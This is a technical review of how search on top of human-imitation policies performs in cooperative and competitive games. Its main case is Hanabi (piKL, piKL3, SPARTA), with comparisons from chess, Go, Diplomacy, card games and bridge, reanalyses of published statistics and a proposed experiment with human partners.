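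The planners in these studies often had to learn how their environment behaves. A Hanabi program is given the rules, so its errors come mainly from wrong guesses about the hidden cards and the players' future moves. The best rollout length with a human partner may therefore differ from the 16 steps that worked best in self-play, where the partner behaved exactly as simulated.

### From self-play policies to imitation policies

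All four blueprints in the rollout-length experiment were trained by reinforcement learning, so they had learned from their own mistakes and could estimate values. A behaviour-cloned policy has neither advantage, so the experiment is only indirect evidence for using short rollouts with imitation policies. More recent evidence from Ataraxos, a program by Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, has the same limitation. It set new records for Hanabi teams of two to five players, but it learned entirely from self-play.

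The program that Hu and colleagues tested with people in 2022 falls between the two cases. Its blueprint, the best response, learned to estimate values through reinforcement learning. But the simulated partner was an imitation policy, and the real partners could take the game into histories that had not come up in either network's training.

Backgammon offers somewhat closer evidence. Tesauro and Galperin added search to three simple networks trained on expert choices, which cut the average loss from their errors by a factor of 3.2 to 3.9 on about 800 test positions. This search played every simulated game to the end. The researchers also found that rollouts of 7 and 11 steps worked well, but only with stronger networks that had learned from self-play. Backgammon also has no hidden cards or partner who could misread a move.

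Jacob and colleagues also played their rollouts to the end of the game when they searched with a human-imitation policy in Hanabi. Neither they nor Tesauro and Galperin compared short and full-length rollouts for a policy trained only on expert or human choices.

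## Tests without human partners

Jacob and colleagues ran the most direct test of search on top of a policy cloned from Hanabi players. Their program looks ahead from the imitation policy itself, while the program that Hu and colleagues later built for games with people starts from a best response. In Jacob and colleagues' tests, the partner was always a program, either the plain imitation policy or a second copy of the searcher, so the partner simulated during search behaved exactly or nearly like the actual one. These conditions favour search, and its results with people could easily be worse.

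### The Hanabi experiment

Jacob and colleagues trained the imitation policy on 235,954 games from Board Game Arena and kept 4,000 others for testing. The policy served as blueprint, anchor and simulated partner. On each turn the program divided 10,000 rollouts equally among the legal moves, played every simulated game to the end and then applied the piKL rule.

SPARTA's exact list of possible hands would fail with people, because a person sometimes makes a move that the imitation policy never would, and such a move rules out every hand on the list. Jacob and colleagues therefore used a learned belief network, as in Learned Belief Search, and trained it on games between copies of the imitation policy. If none of the sampled hands was legal, the program made the imitation policy's move.

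The researchers measured how well the search predicted human moves by running it on positions from the 4,000 human test games and checking whether its top-ranked move matched the person's. They measured strength in 4,000 self-play games per setting. All players sampled their moves in one version and always took the most likely move in the other, and each version had its own belief network.

| λ | Human moves predicted | Likeliest move, one searcher | Likeliest move, both search | Sampled, one searcher | Sampled, both search |
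|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No search | 63.63% | 19.72 | 19.72 | 8.81 | 8.81 |
| 10 | 63.68% | 21.45 | 21.98 | 11.04 | 15.23 |
| 5 | 63.50% | 21.91 | 22.36 | 13.53 | 18.65 |
| 2 | 62.44% | 22.41 | 22.93 | 17.71 | 21.63 |
| 1 | 60.22% | 22.76 | 23.39 | 20.02 | 22.60 |
| 0.5 | 56.04% | 23.07 | 23.72 | 21.16 | 23.11 |
| 0 (no penalty) | 25.30% | 22.78 | 19.98 | 20.56 | 20.23 |

At λ = 10, the program predicted human moves as well as the imitation policy did and still gained 2.3 points when both players searched and took the most likely move. At λ = 2, the setting that Hu and colleagues later used with people, the gain was 3.2 points, but accuracy fell by 1.2 percentage points, which is less than one extra mismatch in a 65-move game. Raising λ above 10 made no clear difference to accuracy, which was 63.71% at λ = 20 and 63.68% at λ = 50, with a standard error of 0.18.

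The accuracy figures come from positions that people reached. They show that a moderate penalty keeps the search from disturbing ordinary play in familiar histories, and they don't measure how the program behaves elsewhere. The self-play scores include histories that people rarely reach, but don't separate them from the others.

When the players took the likeliest move, adding a second searcher cost 2.8 points without a penalty and gained 0.65 at λ = 0.5.

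### How often teams still lost everything

Jacob and colleagues read through games to explain the scores. They found that the imitation policy made mistakes because it sampled moves to which it gave low probability and because it had learned from human games that contained bad moves. The search avoided many of these mistakes, especially those that made the team lose all its lives, while keeping the imitation policy's strategies and signalling conventions.

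This is good evidence that search prevents disasters, but much weaker evidence that unfamiliar histories cause them. Both causes the researchers name can operate in positions that the training data covers well. The researchers also did not count the collapsed games or sort them by how familiar the preceding history was.

The standard errors they published do allow a rough count of the collapses. Multiplying a standard error by √4,000 gives the standard deviation σ of the score in a single game. Let μ be the average score and z the share of games that end at zero. The other games then average μ/(1 − z), and the gap between the two groups alone contributes μ²z/(1 − z) to the variance. This cannot exceed the total variance σ², so

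z ≤ σ² / (σ² + μ²)

The table gives this upper limit for each setting, allowing for rounding in the published errors.

| λ | Likeliest move, one searcher | Likeliest move, both search | Sampled, one searcher | Sampled, both search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No search | 10% | 10% | 55% | 55% |
| 10 | 3.5% | 1.6% | 50% | 29% |
| 5 | 2.5% | 1.0% | 37% | 13% |
| 2 | 1.6% | 0.9% | 17% | 2.5% |
| 0.5 | 0.9% | 0.4% | 3.6% | 0.9% |
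| 0 (no penalty) | 0.9% | 2.0% | 2.8% | 1.9% |

The true shares of games lost could be lower. If scores in the surviving games had a standard deviation of about three points, the imitation policy lost all its points in roughly 8% of games when it took the most likely move and in about half when it sampled. The 8% is plausible, since Dizdarević and colleagues counted 11.4% for a clone with almost the same average score. When both players searched at λ = 2 and took the most likely move, they lost all their points in at most 0.9% of games.

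On that estimate, preventing the collapses would add about 1.7 points to the average, roughly half of the 3.2 points gained at λ = 2. The other half must come from smaller improvements. Dizdarević and colleagues reduced collapses further, to 0.1% or less in two-player games, but they did so through additional training and did not test search.

Average scores alone can be misleading. Two searchers without a penalty averaged 19.98 points, almost the same as the imitation policy's 19.72, but they lost everything in at most 2% of games. Their scores had a standard deviation of about 2.5 points, compared with 6.3 for the imitation policy. The searchers lost a few points in most games, while the imitation policy usually played well but occasionally lost everything.

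A single searcher also seems to have protected the team from its partner's blunders. Without a penalty, at most 2.8% of games ended at zero, even though the partner sampled every move from the imitation policy. If the searcher had avoided only its own failed plays and the partner had kept failing at its usual rate, about 16% of games would have ended at zero. The simulated partner also sampled its moves, so the search could account for these blunders and choose hints or discards that made them less likely. At λ = 2, the estimated share of games ending at zero was about 14%, so a moderate penalty seems to remove most of this protection.

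The unpenalised searcher also provides some indirect evidence about unfamiliar histories. It matched only a quarter of human moves, so its games must often have diverged from human play. With a partner who took the most likely move, at most 0.9% of those games ended at zero. But the searcher chose most of these divergences itself, after simulating what would follow. A person with other conventions could lead the game into positions that the search would never have chosen.

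### Learned beliefs and exact beliefs

With one searcher and the most likely move, the score was 23.07 with a weak penalty and 22.78 without one, a difference of nearly seven standard errors. This may seem surprising, because a penalty can only lower the simulated value of the chosen move.

Jacob and colleagues suggest that the belief network is responsible. It was trained on games between copies of the imitation policy, and the searcher's games differ more from these as the penalty weakens. The network may then predict the hidden cards less accurately, so that the search optimises for hands the player is unlikely to hold. The researchers also ran the original SPARTA, which computes its beliefs exactly. It averaged 23.49 points with one searcher and no penalty, 0.71 more than the version with learned beliefs.

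The comparison shows that errors in the belief network lower the score, but not that they grow in unfamiliar histories, because exact beliefs could also help on ordinary turns. A run with exact beliefs and a weak penalty would test the conjecture. If the network's errors explain why the penalty helps, the penalty should stop helping once the beliefs are exact. Sampling noise could also explain why the penalty helps, because the imitation policy's preference may be a useful tie-breaker between moves with similar estimates.

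Exact beliefs also take up half of SPARTA's computation. With about the same amount of computation, both players can search using learned beliefs, which scored higher (23.72) at λ = 0.5.

### Chess and Go

The same paper tests penalised search in two games that have no hidden information and no partner. Its method there is Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of possible continuations one simulated line at a time. At each position s in the tree, the search follows the move a with the highest value of

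Q(s, a) + c × π(a | s) × √N(s) / (1 + N(s, a))

Here Q is the current estimate of the move's value, π is the imitation policy, and N counts how often the search has visited a position or tried a move. The second term favours moves people make and shrinks as the search tries a move more often. A larger c keeps the program closer to human play, much like a larger λ in Hanabi.

For chess, Jacob and colleagues used the Maia networks, each of which imitates players of one strength on the site Lichess. For Go, they trained a network on about 73,000 professional games. In every case, adding search with 50 simulated lines per move helped predict human moves more accurately.

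| Players predicted | Network alone | With search, best c |
|---|---|---|
| Chess, rating 1100 | 51.1% | 51.3% |
| Chess, rating 1500 | 52.4% | 52.9% |
| Chess, rating 1900 | 53.2% | 54.3% |
| Go professionals | 57.8% | 58.5% |

Search also made the programs much stronger. With some settings, they won more than 90% of games against the network alone and still predicted human moves better than it did. According to Jacob and colleagues, networks that imitate strong players, such as the Maia network for 1900-rated players, tend to play worse than those players. Search seems to supply some of the calculation that the imitation networks lack.

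The researchers did not separate familiar positions from unfamiliar ones, but they found that search improved prediction most when a Maia network had to predict the moves of players stronger than those it had learned from. This suggests that search can help beyond the training data, though the positions themselves may not have been new.

Carlson (2026), in *Matilda*, reports a similar pattern among very strong chess players. His program takes the 16 most likely moves from Maia-3, a newer network that adjusts its predictions to the players' ratings, and has the chess engine Stockfish evaluate them. A small network then learns how far to correct Maia-3's probabilities. This reduced the prediction loss by 4.3% for players rated 2800 to 2900, by 11.9% for those rated 2900 to 3000, and by 21.9% for those above 3000. Carlson argues that Maia-3's rating adjustment is no longer well grounded above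 3000.

The gains below 2800 were under 1%, but most of those positions had no Stockfish evaluations, so the small gains are weak evidence about the value of search. The gain above 2800 is more informative because every position there had evaluations. Paired training runs with and without the evaluations indicate that this gain came from search. The benefit was greatest where Maia-3's top-ranked move failed tactically and the human had avoided it.

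This is the best evidence from these games that search helps more where imitation is weaker, although the top group contains only 105 players. But Carlson measured how well the program predicts people, not how well it plays. Stockfish's evaluations also do not depend on the imitation network, whereas the Hanabi search uses the imitation policy to play out the rest of every simulated game.

### Diplomacy

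Jacob and colleagues first developed piKL for Diplomacy without communication, in which seven players choose their orders simultaneously. For each player, the program took up to 30 likely moves from an imitation policy. It looked one turn ahead, evaluated the resulting positions with a value network trained on human games, and searched for an equilibrium among the players' choices.

One searching program played against six copies of the imitation policy, so equal strength would have earned it about 14.3% of the score. With a penalty weight of λ = 0.1, it earned 21.1% and predicted human moves about as accurately as the imitation policy. At λ = 0.001 it earned 52.7%, compared with 46.5% for the same kind of search without a penalty. A weak penalty had also increased strength in Hanabi.

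The advantage was less certain against mixed opponents. When the researchers drew all seven players at random from a pool of eight programs, piKL with λ = 0.001 averaged 32.9% and the best program without a penalty averaged 31.3%, each with a standard error of about 0.7 points. The imitation policy averaged 7.9%. Unlike in chess and Go, search did not clearly improve the prediction of human moves.

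These results provide limited evidence about unfamiliar histories because the search considers only moves drawn from the imitation policy. If the policy gives a safe move almost no probability, the search will probably never evaluate it, however small the penalty. In Hanabi, the program can avoid this problem by simulating every legal move, since there are at most 20.

### Spades and skat

Spades is a card game for two partnerships, and players cannot see one another's cards. Devlin, Anspoka and colleagues (2016), in *Combining Gameplay Data with Monte Carlo Tree Search to Emulate Human Play*, built a simple model of human play from 27,592 games on a commercial app. In the tree search, they gave a bonus to moves that were likely under the model, and the bonus shrank as the search ran more simulations.

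The program with the bonus won 49.6% (±3.4 points) of 500 games against the same search without it. Its mix of move types was much closer to people's, with the KL divergence falling from 0.114 to 0.029. Play can therefore become more human without losing strength. But the researchers chose settings to keep the two programs about equal, and they did not test the human model without search, so the result does not show how much search adds to imitation.

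A stronger bonus did not always make play more human. At one setting, the program moved away from the human mix again when the bonus lasted too long. The model predicted only 45% of human moves, against 29% for random guessing. Devlin and colleagues compare the result to a novice who copies professionals without understanding the position. They also argue, without testing it in Spades, that pure imitation could fail in new situations, and cite a racing program that crashed whenever it reached a state it had not seen.

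Baier, Sattaur and colleagues (2018), in *Emulating human play in a leading mobile card game*, replaced the simple model with a neural network and added it to the app's own search, and the program again stayed competitive. In earlier work on the app, the search itself made moves that looked like blunders to people, which is the opposite of the Hanabi problem. *Integrating Monte Carlo Tree Search with Knowledge-Based Methods to Create Engaging Play* reports that adding expert knowledge made such moves far less common.

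*Improving Search with Supervised Learning in Trick-Based Card Games* describes a network that learned from human skat games to predict where each hidden card was likely to be. Sampling hands according to these predictions made the skat program's search substantially stronger. This supports the emphasis on beliefs in Hanabi, but the program did not search over an imitation policy.

*Learning Policies from Human Data for Skat* (2019) compares imitation with search directly. When a network imitating human card play replaced the search-based card play of the program Kermit, the program scored 2.79 fewer tournament points per game. Imitating human bidding scored 1.35 points lower than Kermit's bidding when the program took the most likely human bid and 4.14 lower when it sampled; sampling also did worse in Hanabi. The best version made the imitated bids more aggressive and chose the type of game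 by its predicted value, and it beat Kermit's bidding by 1.17 points without any search.

### Bridge bidding

Bridge bidding is closer to Hanabi because partners have to tell each other about their cards through moves whose meanings depend on conventions. *Human-Agent Cooperation in Bridge Bidding* (Lockhart, Burch and colleagues, 2020) started from a million deals played by WBridge5, a hand-written program that follows a standard human bidding system. The cloned policy predicted 93.9% of WBridge5's bids, compared with 64% for human moves in Hanabi, but it had to copy only one consistent player. The researchers warn that their method needs data in which everyone uses the same conventions.

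The search samples deals that fit the bidding so far and plays out the auction after each of up to four likely bids. It then multiplies the policy's probability for each bid by an exponential of the bid's simulated value, as piKL does. The researchers repeatedly trained a new network to imitate the search's results. One version simulated the model of WBridge5 as its partner, and the other simulated a copy of itself.

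Lockhart and colleagues tested both versions with and without a larger search during play. The results below are in international match points (IMPs) per deal, the usual scale for comparing bridge scores. Zero means that the pair did as well as two copies of WBridge5 would have, whether the program partnered WBridge5 or a copy of itself.

| Simulated partner | Actual partner | Network alone | With search |
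|---|---|---|---|
| Model of WBridge5 | WBridge5 | +0.28 | +0.48 |
| Model of WBridge5 | Copy of the program | +0.36 | +0.56 |
| Copy of the program | WBridge5 | +0.11 | +0.12 |
| Copy of the program | Copy of the program | +0.57 | +0.85 |

The original cloned policy scored −0.12 IMPs with WBridge5 and −0.11 with a copy of itself. Search during play then added 0.20 to 0.28 IMPs in three of the four combinations of intended and actual partner. It added almost nothing when the program was set up to play with a copy of itself but was paired with WBridge5. The opposite mismatch did no visible harm, perhaps because a program trained to suit WBridge5 still bids much like it. *A Simple, Solid, and Reproducible Baseline for Bridge Bidding AI* (2024) still calls this work the benchmark in bridge bidding.

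Lockhart and colleagues also discuss how search can exploit the gaps in a policy, citing a warning by Matthew Ginsberg, who wrote an earlier bridge program. Suppose the model of the other players responds foolishly to a bid of seven diamonds. The bid is rare, so the mistake would seldom matter in ordinary play. But the bid would do very well in simulation, so a program that uses search would make it often, even though real opponents would respond sensibly. Lockhart and colleagues saw something similar when they used the cloned policy to simulate the opponents during training. The resulting programs played well against the clone but not against WBridge5 itself.

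Their search also offers no protection in the most unfamiliar auctions. If the bids so far are very unlikely under the model, the program rejects nearly all of the deals it samples. If sampling up to 100,000 deals yields too few rollouts, it follows the network's original probabilities. The Hanabi program of Jacob and colleagues stops searching only when it cannot find a legal hand, so in an unfamiliar history it may continue searching with hands that are legal but unlikely.

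## Tests with human partners

At a 2022 NeurIPS workshop, Hu and colleagues presented two experiments that tested search with human Hanabi players. Their program, piKL3, combines a stronger model of human play, a best response to that model, and search during the game.

### The three parts of piKL3

To build the human model, Hu and colleagues generated 250,000 games in which both players used piKL search, with the cloned policy as the anchor. Each player's λ came from a range centred on 1, 2, 5 or 10. Generating the games took 500 GPUs 42 hours. They then trained a new network on these games and gave it the centre of the range as an extra input, so that one network could imitate players of different strengths. In self-play, the new model averaged between 21.81 points (at λ = 10) and 22.66 (at λ = 1), compared with 19.72 for the cloned policy.

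They next trained a best response to this model with Q-learning, a form of reinforcement learning. It estimates a move's value from the points the move earns and the value of the best move on the player's next turn. Hu and colleagues changed which next move counts as best:

Q(τ, a) ← r + γ Q(τ′, a′), where a′ is the move with the highest Q(τ′, a′) + 0.1 ln π(a′ | τ′)

Here r is the number of points earned, τ′ is the player's history on the next turn, γ is a discount on later points, and π is the cloned policy. The values are therefore learned on the assumption that the program will keep choosing the human move in near-ties later in the game. The best response averaged 22.99 to 23.34 points when paired with the human model, depending on the model's strength setting.

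During the game, piKL3 searches with λ = 2 and 5,000 rollouts per turn. The search is meant to avoid the worst moves in unfamiliar histories. It simulates the partner with a version of the human model trained without the strength input, because a stranger's strength is unknown.

Both the anchor and the program's own moves in the rollouts come from the best response, not from the imitation policy. The best response has already learned from its own mistakes, so it probably makes fewer ruinous moves than an imitation policy would, which leaves less for the search to correct. The experiments with people therefore provide only indirect evidence about search on a pure imitation policy.

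### Single games with strangers

For the first experiment, Hu and colleagues recruited 56 testers through Reddit, Twitter, Facebook advertisements, the Board Game Arena forum and two Discord channels. In random order, each tester played one game with piKL3, one with a plain best response and one with a human expert who had played Hanabi for more than 500 hours. The plain best response was trained with the original cloned policy, without a penalty, and did not search.

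Players could not chat, and everyone had a random username. Both programs waited before moving, and waited longer when several moves had similar values, so that their timing would not reveal which players were programs.

The table shows average scores with standard errors. The researchers did not report how many games ended at zero, so the numbers in brackets are estimates.

| Testers | With human experts | With the plain best response | With piKL3 |
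|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomers (2 people) | 0.00 ± 0.00 (2) | 0.00 ± 0.00 (2) | 10.00 ± 7.07 (1) |
| Beginners (17) | 9.12 ± 2.65 (10) | 14.82 ± 2.42 (5) | 14.47 ± 2.63 (6) |
| Intermediate (23) | 14.57 ± 2.27 (8) | 19.48 ± 1.64 (3) | 18.52 ± 1.79 (4) |
| Experts (14) | 23.14 ± 0.60 (0) | 16.93 ± 2.41 (3) | 19.29 ± 2.14 (2) |
| All (56) | 14.54 ± 1.47 (20) | 16.73 ± 1.27 (13) | 17.18 ± 1.28 (13) |

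Each estimate is the largest number of zeros that the published figures allow under the variance limit used for Jacob and colleagues' self-play games. One fewer zero in any of the larger groups would require the other scores to have a standard deviation of five to seven points, which is unusually large for games that don't collapse. The newcomers' scores with piKL3 must have been 0 and 20, the only scores that fit the published figures.

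piKL3 averaged 0.45 points more than the plain best response, but the standard error of that difference is about 1.8 points. Over all 56 games the gap is 25 points, and 20 of them come from the newcomer who scored 20 with piKL3. Without the two newcomers, the averages would be 17.44 and 17.35. Both programs seem to have lost everything in 13 games, so there is no sign here that the search prevented collapses. The sample is too small to rule out a real difference, though. The 95% confidence interval for the difference in collapse rates extends about 16 percentage points in each direction.

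The lead over the human experts is larger, at 2.64 points, but its standard error is about 1.9 if the games are treated as independent. A gap this large in either direction would arise by chance about 18% of the time. Since every tester played with all three partners, comparing each tester's scores across partners might give a clearer answer, but Hu and colleagues do not report this.

The human experts did very well with other experts but seem to have lost everything in 18 of their 40 games with beginners and intermediate players. Hu and colleagues suggest that experts understand one another because they have settled on a few well-known sets of conventions. They also note that experts tend to play on sites other than Board Game Arena, the only source of the programs' human data.

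### Repeated games with experts

Hu and colleagues expected piKL3 to have a clearer advantage with strong players, because it models them better and should be less vulnerable to errors in unfamiliar histories. In their second experiment, experts alternated between the two programs for up to 20 games in total. They knew which program they were playing with and earned $0.60 per point.

| | Plain best response | piKL3 |
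|---|---|---|
| Valid games | 111 | 113 |
| Average score | 21.21 ± 0.59 | 22.23 ± 0.52 |
| Perfect games | 22.5% ± 4.0 | 31.9% ± 4.4 |
| Zero-score games (estimated) | about 8 | about 6 |
| Average of the other games (estimated) | 22.9 | 23.5 |

The researchers report p-values of 0.097 for the average score and 0.058 for the share of perfect games, and call both results "strongly suggestive". These values match one-sided tests, which consider only whether piKL3 is better. Two-sided tests would give about 0.19 and 0.12. A one-sided test is defensible because the researchers had predicted the direction, but even the one-sided values are above the usual threshold of 0.05.

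The p-values also appear to be calculated as if every game were independent, although each expert could play many games. Alternating between the programs largely cancels differences in skill between experts, but not differences in how well an expert's style suits each program.

If the table's estimates are right, about 0.4 points of piKL3's 1.02-point lead came from fewer collapses. The other 0.6 came from higher scores in games that did not collapse, which fits the larger share of perfect games. A difference of two collapses in more than 200 games could easily be chance. The experts also had time to learn each program's habits and avoid hints it misread, so their later games may have contained fewer unfamiliar histories than a stranger's first game would.

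### Three changes at once

piKL3 differs from the plain best response in its human model, in the penalty used to train its best response, and in its search. Any of these could have produced the higher scores, and the search could even have lost some of the points that the other two gained. Hu and colleagues write that they could not collect enough games to test each component separately, because of their budget and the work of organising games with people. For games with the simulated human model, they report the best response's scores without search but not with it, so those games don't show what the search adds either.

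The better human model plausibly explains at least part of the gain. *AssistanceZero* (2025) provides separate evidence from a cooperative version of Minecraft, in which a program helps a person build a house without being told what it should look like. After ten minutes, people building alone had finished 80% of the house on average. A cloned policy had finished 41%, and a piKL model based on it had finished 75% while predicting human actions almost as well as the cloned policy. In tests with a range of simulated people, the piKL models also seemed to produce the best assistants.

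The published results also do not show how often the search in piKL3 overrode a move that would have lost the last life. Without that number, even a clearly higher average score would not establish that the search works for the reason Hu and colleagues give.

### Later studies of search with people

The closest test of a single policy with and without search comes from chess. In *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search*, Zhang, Jacob and colleagues (2024) trained a network called Allie on 91 million human games. Several versions of Allie, and an older program for comparison, played 7,483 games against 2,412 people on the site Lichess. The table gives the rating at which each version performed against weak and strong opponents.

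| Version of Allie | Against players rated 1100 | Against players rated 2500 |
|---|---|---|
| Moves sampled from the policy | 1134 | 2136 |
| Most likely move | 1799 | 2260 |
| Search, 50 simulated lines per move | 1180 | 2318 |
| Search, more lines where people think longer | 1196 | 2528 |

Against the strongest opponents, a fixed amount of search improved the same policy's performance by 182 rating points, and searching more in positions where people usually take longer improved it by 392. Search also made the policy slightly more accurate at predicting human moves, from 55.7% to 55.9%. Part of the rating gain does not require search, because taking the most likely move alone raised the rating from 2136 to 2260.

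This is good evidence that search can make an imitation policy stronger in games with people. Zhang and colleagues report that the versions without search blundered pieces in ways that strong players do not, but they did not count the blunders or relate them to the training data. In comments after their games, players also complained about Allie's late blunders. Chess differs from Hanabi, where a surprising move may mislead a partner rather than trouble an opponent.

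The comparison in Diplomacy is less direct. Bakhtin and colleagues entered two programs with penalised search in a 200-game tournament with 62 people. The programs averaged 27% and 26% of the score over 50 games each, and a best response to a cloned policy averaged 23%, all with standard errors of about four points. The researchers say these results do not clearly separate their programs from the best response. The programs also differed in training, so the tournament could not isolate the effect of search.

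Two studies of cooperative games tested search with human partners. In *Human-Agent Coordination in Games under Incomplete Information via Multi-Step Intent* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2024), 18 students each worked with a program to guide a token through a maze in which the student and the program saw different walls. Students succeeded 18.5 percentage points more often with the best search program than with one that followed the shortest path. Each student played three games with each program, so the difference was ten games out of 54. Neither program used an imitation policy.

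In the Minecraft study, 16 participants rated an assistant trained with tree search at 3.1 out of 5 for helpfulness, compared with 1.7 for a policy that imitated a human assistant and 4.0 for an expert human. But with a simulated partner, the assistant performed no worse when the researchers used only the trained network during play, without the search, apparently because the network had already learned what it could from the search about that partner. The researchers did not repeat this comparison with people, whose behaviour would be less familiar to the network.

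In the largest of these later Hanabi studies, *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates*, Siu, Peña and colleagues (2025) had 241 people play eight games each with a range of programs. They left out piKL3 because its models were not public, and they tested SPARTA only with other programs as partners.

### The missing comparison

A direct test would compare how well people play with the same policy with and without search. Ideally, the policy would be cloned, since the argument is about imitation, and a second pair of programs could use the best response. Each person would play with every version in random order, without knowing which was which, and all versions would take the same time to move. Using the same shuffles for each version would reduce the effect of luck.

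Researchers can test separate components with human partners. *Distilling LLM Reasoning into an Interpretable Policy Tree for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) compares a complete Overcooked program with two reduced versions, all playing with people. *Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control* (2026) has a useful statistical plan, in which 100 people will each play with four types of program and the analysis will give each person their own baseline.

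The main outcome should be the number of games that end at zero, grouped by how unfamiliar the history was before the fatal play. One measure of unfamiliarity is the average of −ln π over all moves so far, where π is the cloned policy's probability for each move. Researchers could rank this average against held-out human games of the same length. A cloned policy's probabilities are unreliable in unfamiliar histories, so a second network trained on different games would be a useful check.

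Search also changes which histories arise, so comparing only the histories that each version reaches would be misleading. Researchers could instead compute both versions' moves on every turn and play only one of them. Suppose the team has one life left and the version without search would play a card that the searching version discards. Researchers can check the game record to see whether that card would have failed. If so, search prevented a fatal play. Search caused one if it played a failing card that the other version would have discarded. If Hu and colleagues kept their game records and models, they could count both kinds of cases in their 113 games with experts without recruiting anyone.

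This method cannot measure the effect of a hint that nobody gave, because the partner's response is unknown. Testing therefore still requires complete games, and the analysis must include the human partner's failed plays. *The Convention Gap* (Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari, 2026) examined 2,040 games in which people played Hanabi with one of three rule-based programs. Based only on the literal hints and visible cards, the cards people played had a 38% to 41% chance of failing, whichever program they played with. The actual failure rate was 34.4% with a program that ignored the intent behind hints and 14.4% with one that reasoned about it.

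How many games would such a study need? If a share p of games ends at zero without search and a share q with it, the number of games per version is roughly

n = 7.85 × [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] / (p − q)²

The factor 7.85 gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference in a two-sided test at the 5% level. The plain best response lost everything in about 7% of its games with experts. Detecting a reduction to 3.5% would take about 630 games per version, or 1,270 in total. With testers of mixed skill, the rate was about 23%, and detecting a reduction by half would take about 330 games in total. But many of those losses probably come from inexperienced players' own mistakes, which search may not prevent. If the rate fell only to 17%, detecting the change would take about 1,400 games in total.

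Showing that search helps mainly in unfamiliar histories would take more games. Suppose that half of all collapses follow unfamiliar histories, and that search prevents three quarters of those but only one quarter of the others. Detecting this difference would take roughly 2,700 games with experts or 800 with players of mixed skill. Computing both versions' moves on every turn could lower these numbers, because it would also count fatal plays that the version not in control would have made.

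If each person played eight games, 1,270 games would require about 160 people. Siu and colleagues collected about 1,900 games, and in *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (2026), 94 people played six games each, so the smaller comparisons are realistic. A limit on games per person would also help, because two participants made 53% of the human plays in the data that Fukushima and colleagues examined.

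The human proxies that Dizdarević and colleagues host could provide a cheaper first test. Entering one policy twice, once with search and once without, would yield 2,000 games. But the proxies all follow the H-Group's conventions, so these games would leave out many of the unfamiliar histories that arise with partners who play differently.

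## When beliefs about the cards or the partner are wrong

piKL3 uses its model of the human partner twice. It reads the partner's past moves to infer which cards the program holds, and it predicts the partner's next moves in the rollouts. Hu and colleagues trained the belief network on games with a version of the human model in the partner's seat, and the same version makes the partner's moves in the simulated games. If a real partner learned Hanabi under other conventions, both steps can go wrong for the same reason.

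A wrong prediction of the partner's reply mostly distorts the value of moves that depend on it, such as hints, but a wrong belief about the cards can distort the value of the program's own next play. This can happen even when the team has one life left and simulating a single step should be enough to reveal the danger.

### A hint that the model misreads

When the partner makes move m and the player observes o, the probability of each possible hand c changes as follows:

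new b(c) = b(c) × π(m | c) × g(o | c) / Σ_c′ b(c′) × π(m | c′) × g(o | c′)

As in SPARTA, b(c) is the hand's probability before the move, and π(m | c) comes from the partner model. For a hint, g(o | c) is 1 if the hand matches the hint and 0 otherwise. The sum runs over all possible hands. Lerer and colleagues describe this as two updates in one, since g comes from the rules and π from the partner's policy. The rules are the same with every partner, so only the update from the partner's policy can make the program's beliefs wrong.

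Suppose the team has 18 points and one life left, as in the earlier example. The partner names green, which marks one new card. Based on the visible cards and the hint's literal content, the card has a 30% chance of being playable. The model was learned from players who mostly give such a hint when the card should be played.

| | Card is playable | Card is not playable |
|---|---|---|
| Belief from the literal content | 0.30 | 0.70 |
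| Model's probability of this hint | 0.60 | 0.05 |
| Product | 0.180 | 0.035 |
| New belief | 0.84 | 0.16 |

The real partner has no such convention and would give the hint with a probability of 0.20 in either case, so the belief should have stayed at 30%. With the wrong belief, playing the card seems to be worth 0.84 × 21 ≈ 17.6 points, when it is really worth 6.3. Discarding is still worth 20, so the search ranks the two moves correctly, but the gap between them has shrunk from 13.7 points to 2.4. This is too small to override an anchor weighted 45 to 1 toward the play, and the team loses everything 70% of the time.

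If p is the believed chance that the card is playable, the search discards at λ = 2 only if

20 − 21p > 2 ln 45, which means p < 0.59

The table gives this limit for other values of λ. To move the belief from 30% past the limit, the model must assign the hint a higher probability when the card is playable than when it is not, and the last column shows the ratio required.

| λ | Search discards if p is below | Likelihood ratio that defeats it |
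|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.95 | 47 |
| 0.5 | 0.86 | 15 |
| 1 | 0.77 | 7.9 |
| 2 | 0.59 | 3.4 |
| 3 | 0.41 | 1.6 |

A stronger penalty therefore makes the search less tolerant of errors in the belief. At λ = 2, a hint is enough to cause the fatal play if the model gives it four times the probability when the card is playable as when it isn't, and many ordinary conventions have a larger ratio. Lowering λ makes the search more tolerant but also takes play further from the games on which the belief network was trained.

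### When no possible hand is left

SPARTA's exact belief has a more visible weakness. Suppose three hands remain on its list and the blueprint would discard on seeing any of them, but the partner gives a hint. All three products and their sum are then zero, so the formula divides zero by zero. Jacob and colleagues point out that the search then has to stop. According to Hu and colleagues, even a slight departure from the blueprint can cause this.

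The list usually loses the true hand before it becomes empty. If the model always makes its most likely move, the true hand drops off the list the first time the partner makes a different one. The cloned policy's first choice matches the human move about 64% of the time. If that rate applied independently to every move, the true hand would still be on the list after five partner moves in only about one game in nine (0.64^5 ≈ 0.11).

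The search cannot detect a wrong belief until the list of possible hands is empty. Suppose two likely hands have a combined probability of 99% and a third has 1%. If the blueprint would give the observed hint only on seeing the third hand, the exact belief update raises that hand's probability to 100%. Every rollout will then use that hand, even though the hint came from a stranger who may not follow the blueprint.

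### What a learned belief changes

A belief network gives some probability to many hands after any history, so it doesn't run out of candidates as a list of possible hands can. Hu and colleagues consider this critical for play with people, whose moves will differ from the model's predictions. They write that the network can often generalise to such cases, but they don't measure how well.

The program still rejects illegal hands, so Jacob and colleagues drew twice as many as they needed. With 10,000 rollouts and 20 legal moves, that meant drawing 1,000 hands to get 500. This check fully protects against the mistake with the doomed 2, because every hand that fits the hint has a 2 in that position and no 2 can be played. It doesn't help with the green card, which is playable in some legal hands and not in others. If the card is playable in 84% of the hands the network produces, all of those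 hands pass the check.

If too few legal hands remain, the planner can fall back on the blueprint's move, but the blueprint may be just as unreliable in that history.

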